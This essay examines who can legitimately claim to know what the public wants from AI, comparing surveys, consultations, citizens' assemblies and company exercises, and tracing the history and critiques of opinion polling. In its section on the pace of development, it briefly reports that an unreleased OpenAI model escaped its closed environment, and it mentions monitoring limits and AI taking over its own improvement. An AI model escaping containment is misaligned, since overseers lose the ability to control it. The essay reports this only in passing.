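# Who Gets to Declare What the Public Wants from AI

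## What it means to say the public wants something from AI

Governments, companies, campaigners and researchers all make claims about what the public wants from artificial intelligence (AI), such as stricter rules or slower development. They arrive at these claims by polling people, inviting comments, convening citizen panels or questioning a product's users, and different methods can give different answers to what looks like the same question. Public opinion broadly means what a population thinks about a matter, but scholars dispute whether that is the sum of people's private answers or something people form together in public debate.

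A dispute from the summer of 2026 shows why the procedure matters. On 13 July a group of economists and AI researchers released a four-sentence statement warning that AI could bring a larger economic transformation than the Industrial Revolution, and a much faster one. The more than 200 signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). In August the political theorist Hélène Landemore pointed out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but mentioned society only once, as the beneficiary. Her essay, which ends by asking who "we" is, finds the same gap in two forecasts of AI's future. One treats the public as a population to protect, and the other treats it as an audience to mobilise.

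A defender of the signatories could reply that policymakers already represent the public, since voters choose them. That reply is weaker for the statement's language about steering AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Deciding which direction benefits society is a value choice that facts alone do not settle, and voters do not elect economists or technology leaders.

### Three decisions

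People claim a public mandate for three decisions in particular: how AI models behave by default, what the law requires of the companies that develop them, and how fast those companies build the most capable systems. Different people make each of these decisions today.

Default behaviour is the most everyday of them. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, it could write the plan or first raise the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI wants its models to write the plan. This guidance is in the company's Model Spec, which is a behaviour document, a company's written statement of how its models should act. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and a broad group from across the company's departments approves the final text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but approval stays inside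 the company. OpenAI accepts that much of this is a matter of values, and that a more intelligent model would not settle the trade-offs.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and lists several Claude models among its contributors. A small internal team wrote it with advice from a handful of outside experts, as Landemore observes, and without input from the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude.

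Legislatures and regulators decide what the law requires of developers, and elections give the public some influence over them. But the companies have also had a large part in the federal response. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Company leaders also propose what those laws should contain. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the principles for legislation published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which include testing, auditing and a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

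The companies largely set the pace of development. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its closed environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In November its chief scientist proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea, released comparable data and described drawbacks of the proposed measure. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang doubt that such agreements can hold, because each company and government fears that a rival will race ahead. They want a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments to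 have a role.

The decisions overlap, since a legal limit on the pace of AI development would move that decision from companies to a legislature. They differ in how easily a person can avoid their effects. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often change it, or switch products with some effort, but nobody can opt out of the pace of AI development. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the moral case for making a decision democratically grows stronger when it affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the resources the process requires.

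### Four procedures and the steps they share

Most claims about what the public wants from AI rest on one of four procedures. One is the survey, which asks a sample of a population fixed questions and reports the answers as percentages. People usually answer alone, within minutes and without preparation, so the results depend heavily on the sample and the wording.

An open consultation is a public invitation to comment on a policy. Respondents select themselves, which tends to favour people and organisations with a stake in the matter. According to the Consultation Guru blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), "Who is in the room?" is a recurring issue in consultation work.

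A minipublic is a group that organisers choose by lottery (sortition), usually with adjustments to make it resemble the population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and report their views. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

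An AI developer runs a company exercise to learn how people think its products should behave or what they hope to get from them. Company exercises differ from other kinds more in their commissioner, the body that orders the exercise and sets its question, than in their method. OpenAI has asked people to rank chatbot answers, Anthropic has interviewed its users, and Meta has convened online discussions that resemble a minipublic.

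In all four, someone chooses the people and the question, decides whether to inform the participants, combines the answers, and decides whether to act on the result. Ovadya and colleagues describe the inputs to a deliberative process as a "constituent population" and a "remit", the prompt that fixes the scope of the decision. The commissioner has often settled both before any member of the public speaks. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes how the company sought public views on its Model Spec, is detailed enough to show the discretion at each step.

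OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. Anthropic invited users of Claude.ai to its interviews, so people who avoid AI altogether could not take part. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* research page has the headline "What 81,000 people want from AI" and explains in the text below that the company invited Claude.ai users. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* is more exact and attributes the answers to Claude users.

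OpenAI's staff selected prompts whose ideal response is open to dispute, generated four candidate responses to each, and asked participants to rank the four and explain their rankings. They did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer but could not choose the topics.

Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, and the design included no discussion among participants. Members of the Snohomish assembly worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or more than 25 hours each. Giving participants more time and information also gives organisers discretion, because they have to choose the speakers and briefing material.

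To combine the rankings and compare them with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to its reading of the document. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI reported that participants largely agree with the Spec. The company also warned that a different model might interpret the Spec differently, and that training on human preferences had probably influenced this one. The 80% therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. An aggregation rule, which turns many people's answers into one collective result, always involves some choice like this. In Snohomish, the organisers reported recommendations that won "strong consensus"; more might have qualified if the threshold had been a bare majority.

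The last step is uptake, which is what the decision-maker does with the result. Disagreements with the Spec clustered around political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI system each turned these into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review adopted some, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants.

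None of this implies bad faith, since OpenAI published these limits itself and any procedure requires such choices.

 Two honest commissioners could still choose differently at each step and come back with different accounts of what the public wants.

### Where legitimacy comes from

A decision is legitimate when people who disagree with it still have reason to accept it, as the losers of a fair election do. Legitimacy differs from popularity, so a rule with 70% support may lack legitimacy if the people who made it refused to hear from those it burdens.

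One source of legitimacy is who took part, because people have more reason to accept a decision if those it affects, or a fair sample of them, had a hand in it. Another is how fair the process was, including whether each side got a hearing and whether outsiders can check what happened. The third is how good the results are, whoever produced them. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Ovadya and colleagues find related ideas in the usual justifications of democracy, which are based on people's moral equality, open deliberation and the possibility that many minds reach better decisions.

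An exercise can do well on one of these and badly on another. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from roughly 1,000 Americans. The model trained on those principles was less biased than the standard one in some areas, which Landemore takes as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as confer legitimacy. But an argument from results would favour the company's staff if they had written the better principles. Such arguments are also hard to use when deciding the pace of development, because the results come after the decision. Decisions about pace therefore have to be justified more by participation and fair process.

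Landemore concedes that a consultation through AI platforms might draw on an unrepresentative part of humanity, and that a document based on such input would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions without voiding them. This shows that people can repair a flawed beginning, but it gives those left out little reason to accept the arrangement in the meantime.

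### Preferences, judgements and the power to decide

A raw preference is the answer a person gives on the spot from what they already know, while a considered judgement is the view they reach after learning the relevant facts, hearing opposing arguments and weighing the drawbacks. OpenAI's exercise mostly collected raw preferences. The company gives the example of participants judging erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. They might have ranked the responses the same way after thinking about both, but we cannot know that from the exercise.

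Considered judgements seem the better guide when a policy forces trade-offs, but only the people who took part in the deliberation hold them. Forty residents of Snohomish County spent three weekends studying the government's use of AI. Their neighbours did not, so the assembly's conclusions are at best evidence of what the county would think if everyone had gone through the same process. Raw preferences have the advantage that people actually hold them. A commissioner can collect both, as The Health Foundation did for *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), which combines nationally representative polling with a UK-wide deliberative exercise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a more basic objection. It argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study enduring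 publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

A considered judgement on the pace of AI development also needs facts that the companies hold. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see inside AI laboratories, and gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A panel judging the pace would depend heavily on disclosures like these, and the companies choose most of what they disclose.

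Even a well-informed public judgement may be only advice. Ovadya and colleagues use a scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, to distinguish advice from authority, and illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may persuade people. At level 0 the company writes the rules alone. At level 1 a public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it wishes. At level 2 the process produces finished rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the company has no veto. At level 4 conditions set in advance trigger a binding process, so the company no longer chooses when one starts. At level 5 the public system also decides when and how such processes run.

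On this scale, Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also belongs there, because OpenAI decided through internal review what to adopt. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual social media posts, reaches level 4, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. A process can therefore have power without being representative, or the reverse. More power is not always better, because a binding process with poorly informed or unrepresentative members can lock in a bad decision.

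Institutions can also share authority with the public without handing over the whole decision. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who must respond quickly to an emergency, and that assemblies could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Officials would still decide how to respond during the emergency.

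## How opinion polls gained authority in policy

Nobody has to act on an opinion poll, so it would reach level 1 at most on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use. But people who claim to know what the public wants often cite a poll first. Polls gained this authority in the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, through newspapers and market research. They gained it mainly by forecasting elections, which the leading pollsters considered one of their least useful activities.

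### The 1936 election

American newspapers had run straw polls, informal counts of how people meant to vote, since 1824. By the 1920s the best known belonged to the Literary Digest, a weekly magazine that mailed mock ballots to millions of people. Every ballot came with a subscription form, and other papers reported the running totals as news. Fulda (2011), in *The Market Place of Political Opinions*, treats the polls as a very successful advertising strategy. They had also been accurate. In 1932 the magazine sent out more than 20 million ballots and came within half a percentage point of Franklin Roosevelt's share of the vote.

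In 1936, *The Literary Digest* polled the public on the presidential race between Roosevelt and the Republican Alf Landon. The magazine posted about 10 million ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations, and received nearly 2.4 million back. *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) reported the totals and stressed that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They gave Landon 57% of the two-party vote, but Roosevelt won the election with 62.5% of it.

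George Gallup, a market researcher at an advertising agency, had founded the American Institute of Public Opinion a year earlier. His interviewers had to fill quotas for sex, age and income, but chose the individuals themselves. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* puts his sample at 50,000, about a fiftieth of the Digest's. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gallup scorecard*, his last poll gave Roosevelt 55.7% against Landon, which correctly predicted the winner but underestimated his share by about seven points.

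Elmo Roper, who polled for Fortune magazine, was more accurate than Gallup that year, coming within 1.2 points. But *Taking 'the pulse of democracy'* (Hawbaker, 1993) recounts that Fortune printed his figures only after the election, reportedly because its editors had been sure that Landon would win. Gallup was much better at publicity. In July, weeks before the Digest posted its ballots, he announced in his newspaper column that the Digest's poll would put Landon ahead by 56 to 44. He had sent postcards to 3,000 people on the kind of lists the Digest used, and his prediction was within about a point of its final figure.

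Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, shows that the Digest picked the wrong winner because Landon's supporters were more likely than Roosevelt's to return their ballots. He finds that Gallup's explanation, which became the textbook one, is mostly wrong. Gallup had said that people with telephones and cars were richer than average and so voted Republican. Lusinchi reanalysed a Gallup survey from May 1937 that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had sent it back. After weighting, about 54% of telephone and car owners had voted for Roosevelt. The Digest's poll would also have shown a majority for Roosevelt if everyone on its mailing list had replied. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

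Lusinchi divides the error by comparing Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote in the election (62.5%), on the whole mailing list (56.6%) and among those who replied (42.9%):

- The mailing list accounts for 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points.
- Nonresponse accounts for 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points.

The exact split between the mailing list and nonresponse is uncertain because it depends on the memories of 764 people, 64% of whom claimed to have returned a ballot when the true rate was 24%. Using the same survey, the political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In both analyses, the Digest would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. Gallup's imitation of the Digest poll cannot resolve the difference, since his postcards presumably suffered from the same nonresponse. The distinction matters for any exercise that people can choose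 to ignore, because a better mailing list would not have corrected the Digest's forecast.

### Gallup's democratic argument

Gallup wanted polls to inform legislators as well as predict elections. He argued that between elections, legislators heard mainly from party machines and pressure groups, which he called "minorities representing themselves as the majority". Regular polls would let ordinary people speak for themselves and let legislators check what lobbyists told them. He said that if government was supposed to rest on the will of the people, somebody ought to find out what that will was. He often quoted James Bryce, who in *The American Commonwealth* (1888) had looked forward to a time when the majority's will could be known at any moment. Roper claimed that polls were even more democratic than elections because they reached people who never voted.

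This is a good argument against lobbyists, because a poll can contradict an industry group's claim that the country is behind it, and before 1935 such claims were hard to counter. But the argument depends on people having opinions on an issue before anyone asks, which the sociologists Herbert Blumer and Pierre Bourdieu later disputed. It also depends on the sample representing the whole public.

Gallup's samples did not mirror the whole population, because he designed them as a "miniature electorate" of likely voters to forecast elections. In 21 of his surveys from 1936 and 1937, women made up 34% of respondents. African Americans made up 1.9%, although they were about 10% of the population (Igo, 2006, *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*). Gallup acknowledged that he left out non-voting groups, in the South and elsewhere, except on questions about social issues. The polls were meant to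 give people a voice between elections, but they largely left out Black southerners whose states barred them from voting.

### Newspapers, clients and the White House

Gallup's first column, published in about forty newspapers in October 1935, was about policy. It reported that 60% of respondents thought the government was spending too much on relief and recovery, rather than too little or about the right amount. By 1940 the column ran three times a week in 106 papers and reached an estimated 8 million people. Newspapers later set up their own polling operations. Meyer (1990), who defends journalists' use of survey methods, says they rely too heavily on a "referendum model" of opinion, whose chief virtue is that readers understand it easily. Gallup's company has since adopted the word. Morales, in *Get a Clear Answer*, describes its "Gallup referendum", a question that summarizes a bill before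 Congress and asks whether people are for or against it.

The column did not cover its costs, so market research kept the Gallup Poll going. Some of the poll's surveys combined corporate clients' questions with political ones. The clients could not independently check the findings about consumers, so they judged the method by its election forecasts. Igo shows that this is why Gallup and Roper kept forecasting elections, although neither thought it socially useful.

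Nobody counts how many people think relief spending is too high, so newspaper readers had to judge that figure by the pollsters' record in elections. They assumed that a pollster who could predict a vote could also measure an opinion. That inference is weaker than it looks, because voters in an election poll choose between candidates who have campaigned for months, while a respondent to an issue poll may never have considered the question. The issue polls also had smaller samples and fewer checks. Alfred Politz, a market researcher, objected in 1948 that getting the ratio of Roosevelt to Dewey voters right did not prove that a pollster could get the ratio of butter purchases right.

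Roosevelt adopted opinion polling early. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, polled for his administration with Gerard Lambert, an advertising man famous for selling Listerine. Drawing on the historian Richard Steele, Igo argues that Roosevelt used polls less to learn what the public wanted than to win support for what he had already decided to do. Cantril and Lambert's reports included advice on how an attitude "might be corrected". Gallup, by contrast, described polls as a way for citizens to instruct their government, although he relied on the same technique. The wartime agencies also bought opinion research, and Roper advised several of them.

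In 1944 Gallup underestimated the Democratic vote for the third presidential election in a row, and a committee of the House of Representatives investigated. It cleared him of wrongdoing but advised him to disclose when he had adjusted his results. Just before he testified, researchers at Princeton published a survey on Americans' attitudes to polling. Only 56% of respondents had heard of opinion polls, and half of that group paid no attention to the results. The researchers nevertheless called the findings "a striking vote of confidence". According to Fulda, it was the only representative survey of its kind in those years.

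### The failure of 1948 and the repair

In 1948 all the major pollsters forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Gallup's last poll had Dewey ahead by 49.5% to 44.5%, but Truman won by 49.5% to 45.1%. Gallup had underestimated Truman's share of the two-party vote by about five points. The 1936 poll that made Gallup famous had a larger error but predicted the right winner.

Newspapers cancelled their subscriptions and Walt Disney's company dropped its contract with Gallup. Eight days after the election, the Social Science Research Council, which represents academic social scientists, appointed a committee of inquiry. Its members worried that the affair would discredit survey research in general. They found no bad faith but "much evidence of bad judgment", and thought the pollsters had served the demands of journalism rather than science. They also identified eight steps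 in forecasting where error could enter, and warned that errors as large could happen again.

Gallup blamed the error on the decision to stop interviewing nearly two weeks before the vote. The pollsters had also underestimated turnout among industrial workers, black voters and women on low incomes. The assumptions that had made their samples unrepresentative of the public now made their forecasts less accurate too. Academic critics had pointed out such problems for years, but the pollsters made serious changes only once their clients were alarmed.

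The main remedy was the probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen and the interviewer no longer decides whom to approach. Roper tried this in New York in 1949. One of his interviewers spent most of an afternoon on one side of a Harlem block that had no tenant lists or individual doorbells, where residents suspected her of being a bill collector. The method was also expensive, costing up to five times as much as quota sampling by one social scientist's estimate. Gallup began to sample by election precinct and gave interviewers fixed rules about which homes to visit and whom to ask for.

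Polls probably regained trust more because of the state of the market than because of better sampling. Newspapers had replaced the Digest with Gallup in 1936, but they had no replacement for Gallup in 1948, and editors believed that their readers still wanted polls. A run of correct forecasts, starting with the Canadian election of 1949, completed the recovery. Polling later grew enormously. The Wilson Quarterly (2001) reports that the largest American archive of polls held about 9,000 questions from the 1960s and more than 150,000 from the 1990s.

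Probability sampling has been the benchmark since the 1950s, but nobody has the power to enforce it. In 2018, two footballers in Germany's national team posed for photographs with Turkey's president. The online pollster Civey reported that 80% of German adults no longer wanted them in the team, while its older rival Forsa found that 71% saw no reason to leave them out. Both companies called their results representative. Forsa and two other institutes complained to the German Press Council that Civey's method did not justify that claim. According to *Polling, Power and Legitimacy* (Griessl, 2023), the council replied that journalists had no duty to check a survey's scientific basis.

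### From newspaper feature to official series

Gallup exported his polls as a brand. He founded a British institute in 1937, and French researchers who had met him in the United States set up their own in 1939. Institutes followed in Denmark that same year and in Sweden in 1941. By 1947, Gallup institutes from eleven countries were holding joint conferences. In nearly every country, market researchers supplied the method and a newspaper paid for the results.

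The newspaper paying for a poll could also influence what people were asked. In Britain the client was the News Chronicle, a harsh critic of Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler. The first poll it published, a few weeks after the Munich agreement of 1938, measured Chamberlain's popularity and whether people believed the peace would last. Other subjects rarely came up. Fulda lists race relations, big business and social inequality among those that the media companies paying for polls had little interest in. In Canada, the newspaper publishers' association considered a survey on the reputation of the press and decided against it.

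Governments eventually commissioned regular polls in their own name. The European Commission launched the Eurobarometer in 1974 under Jacques-René Rabier, one of its former senior officials, and has surveyed people in every member state since, usually about a thousand in each of the larger countries. A special edition in 2017 covered robots and AI, and 88% of respondents agreed that these technologies require careful management. Such a series has steadier funding and a longer record of results than any newspaper poll. But the Commission also proposes EU laws, so it may already have a policy to promote on the subjects it chooses to ask about.

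### Whether polls change policy

Gallup's argument implies that policy should follow opinion once politicians can see what it is. Political scientists have tested this in several ways.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), searched American surveys from 1935 to 1979 for questions asked more than once in the same words. They found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, and checked whether policy had changed by one year after the later survey. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in 33%; the rest were unclear. When policy changed, it therefore moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched opinion more often when the shifts were large and lasting and the issues were prominent.

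Whether this match between opinion and policy is impressive depends on how one counts cases where policy did not change. If the direction of policy changes were random, half would match opinion anyway, and when the public wants change and gets none, policy has hardly followed opinion. Page and Shapiro examined whether opinion or policy changed first, and concluded that opinion affected policy more than the reverse. Timing is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out a common cause, such as a war or recession, which may change people's minds within weeks and the law a year later.

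Politicians may be another common cause of changes in both opinion and policy. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Shapiro used interviews, White House records and news coverage to study President Bill Clinton's failed health reform of 1993–94 and the Republican Congress that followed. They concluded that both sides had largely settled on policies for their own reasons, then used polls and focus groups to find the words and arguments most likely to win people over. Jacobs and Shapiro call this "crafted talk". Roosevelt had done much the same fifty years earlier. If such a campaign works, opinion shifts before the law does, and in data like Page and Shapiro's the public appears to have led. Case studies can reveal how officials used a poll, which statistics on hundreds of issues cannot, but two famous fights may not be typical.

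In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose opinions predict policy, using 1,779 proposed changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, added the positions of major interest groups, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. Middle-income support predicted adoption when considered alone. When all three were in the same statistical model, its coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Even changes with 80% public support were adopted only about 43% of the time.

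Critics accept much of the data but doubt the conclusion drawn from it. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so the model has to estimate each group's influence from the minority of cases in which they differ. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which ordinary citizens had influence and found that a model of this kind could still fail to detect it. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Peter Enns (2015) added that ordinary people are often well represented because the affluent agree with them. Gilens replied that this is "democracy by coincidence", which gives the majority no power of its own.

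The critics have shown that the 0.03 figure is too fragile to prove that ordinary people have no influence, but not that they have much. All of these figures are correlations, and the low success rate of popular proposals may be due as much to the many ways of blocking a bill in Washington as to the power of the rich.

Even a well-measured link between public opinion and policy does not show that polling made the difference, because opinion can also affect policy through elections, protests or letters. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) tested the effect of polling directly. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, and sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents. Because the recipients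 were chosen at random, this is the clearest evidence that a poll can change legislators' votes, though it concerns one session and an issue on which legislators knew little about local opinion.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) had less success on a larger scale. They offered 2,346 American legislators an online dashboard of their constituents' views on prominent issues. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

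## The case against treating polls as the public's voice

Butler and Nickerson studied whether legislators use polls, as did Kalla and Porter. Critics of polling question whether legislators who did so would be following public opinion at all. Sociologists disagree about this, as Beaud and Kaufmann (1999) describe in *Policing Opinions*. Some regard public opinion as an artefact that gives policies legitimacy, while others regard it as the sum of the individual answers that polls record. Blumer and Bourdieu, the two best-known critics, were less absolute, since both thought polls had proper uses. Neither relied on the common complaint that samples are unrepresentative.

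### Equal answers and unequal groups

Blumer put his objection to a meeting of American sociologists in December 1947, less than a year before the pollsters wrongly forecast Dewey's victory. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948) he was willing to assume that respondents' answers were valid. His argument has three premises:

1. Public opinion affects what a society does only when it reaches the people who have to act on it, such as legislators and administrators.
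2. It reaches them largely through organised groups such as unions, trade associations and farmers' organisations. These groups differ in power, and officials weigh each view by the backing they think it has.
3. A poll counts all respondents equally. It does not record whether they speak for a group, have a following or intend to do anything about their opinion.

Blumer concluded that polls measure something other than public opinion as it works in society. A legislator cannot learn from a percentage whether the people behind it are powerful or isolated, or whether they will soon forget the matter. Blumer did not accept successful election forecasts as a defence of polling. A sample of equal individuals suits a study of who buys toothpaste. It also suits an election, because voters act separately and their ballots count equally, but people do not influence policy that way between elections.

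One can accept this description and still defend polls, because the opinions that reach officials may not be the ones that ought to count. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued this in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). Richer and better-educated people have more of the resources needed to write to officials, give money and campaign, so officials hear disproportionately from them. A good survey includes people who would never write to an official and counts each person once. Verba saw this equal weighting, which Blumer criticised, as what makes surveys democratic.

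Blumer had anticipated this defence. He replied that it concerns what public opinion ought to be, and so cannot show that polls measure public opinion as it is. He was right about that, and Gilens and Page's later estimates of interest-group influence fit his account. But someone who claims a public mandate is also claiming something about whose views ought to count. In a footnote, Blumer allowed that a poll-like referendum could at best be a "corrective supplement" to organised opinion, which is nearly all that Gallup's case for using polls to check lobbyists requires.

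### Who answers, and who chooses the questions

Verba's argument assumes that if a survey approaches people equally, it also gets answers from them equally. Bourdieu (1973) gave reasons to doubt this in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, arguing that every poll assumes everyone can have an opinion, all opinions have the same weight, and people agree on which questions should be asked. He rejected all three assumptions and thought they would distort even a technically perfect poll.

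Bourdieu's evidence that not everyone has an opinion came from people who did not reply to poll questions. In French polls, women failed to reply more often than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. The gap between more and less educated people widened when a question required knowledge. On moral questions, such as whether to punish children, non-reply rates differed little between social classes. Bourdieu gave the example of a poll in which 20% support the government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not reply. If a newspaper leaves out the 30% who did not reply, the figures become 29% support and 71% opposition.

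Pollsters can publish how many people gave no opinion, and many do, but that does not reveal what those people would want. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Adam Berinsky found that disadvantaged Americans, who have the most to gain from social welfare programmes, were more likely to answer "don't know" when asked about those programmes. Polls therefore understated support for them. Surveys probably still represent poorer people better than letters to officials do, but they do not give everyone an equal voice.

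Bourdieu's objection to equal weighting resembles Blumer's. He observed that a minister of education responds to telephone calls and visits from the heads of elite institutions, and would act differently if he followed a poll. Verba could reply that this is a good reason to consult the poll. Bourdieu added that people form opinions differently in a crisis, when they must choose between groups that have already taken sides. If so, polls taken in calm times would be a poor guide to what people will support later. Repeated polling can track such a shift once it begins but cannot easily predict one.

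The objection about which questions deserve asking has the most direct evidence. Bourdieu's team searched the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions on education after the protests of May 1968, but fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but rarely whether the curriculum should change. The political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg found similar gaps in the United States. *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (2001), a translated chapter of his 1986 book *The Captive Public*, counts about forty outbreaks of racial violence in 1970. That year, two of the 162 questions in Gallup's national poll were about U.S. race relations.

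Both men concluded that pollsters mostly ask what their clients want to know. Open questions partly remedy this. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which can reveal a neglected subject. But if many people answer "schools", someone still has to decide what to ask about schools.

### People who changed their answers

Bourdieu studied the people who gave no reply. Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, suspected that many of those who did reply had no opinion on the question before the interviewer asked. Their answers are called non-attitudes. *Opinion-Attitude Methodology*, a 1946 review, had already pointed out that pollsters might be measuring something "nonexistent prior to the gauging process".

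Converse used surveys in which Michigan researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that the correlations between answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relationship. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

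Converse had two reasons to doubt that these people had changed their minds. The overall percentages barely moved, so changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Also, answers given four years apart matched about as well as answers given two years apart, although real changes of mind should accumulate over time.

He proposed instead that some respondents had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random. Everyone with a fixed opinion would take the same side twice, and so would half of the others by chance. If *p* is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *p* = 0.3, so about 70% of respondents would be answering a typical question at random.

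The model can also be tested. If it is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This held almost perfectly for a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The results for the other questions were close to the prediction, and a small amount of real change in opinion could explain the difference.

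Christopher Achen blamed vague questions for the inconsistency in people's answers. The question on power and housing combines two industries, so someone who wanted public housing and private electricity could answer either way. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), he estimated the error such vagueness would cause and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. His model assumes that people have stable views which the questions measure badly. It also explains why answers four years apart matched as well as those two years apart, since random errors do not build up over time. In another reanalysis, in 1979, Robert Erikson rejected the literal form of Converse's model.

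If Achen is right, pollsters can largely solve the problem by asking several questions on a subject and averaging the answers, though this cannot help with people who have no view to measure. Suppose that 40% of the variation in answers to one question reflects people's real views and the rest is random error. Under the standard formula for combining comparable questions, the share reflecting real views rises to 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 87%, for the average of ten questions. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) found that averages of many questions were much more stable than single answers.

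Other evidence suggests that bad questions are only part of the explanation. Answers to a single question about party loyalty are roughly as stable as those long averages. Converse and Roy Pierce also found that French politicians gave steadier answers than French voters to identical questions, so the same wording worked better for people who had thought about the issues. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* describes the dispute as ongoing. Smith argued that there is a continuum between having an attitude and having none, which seems more plausible than Converse's two groups. Where most people fall on it probably depends on how familiar they are with the issue.

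### Opinions on a law that did not exist

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati measured non-attitudes directly by asking people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. Respondents could not have had a prior opinion for a vague question to distort, yet 33% took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" (University of Cincinnati, 2019). Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26% to 31% offered an opinion.

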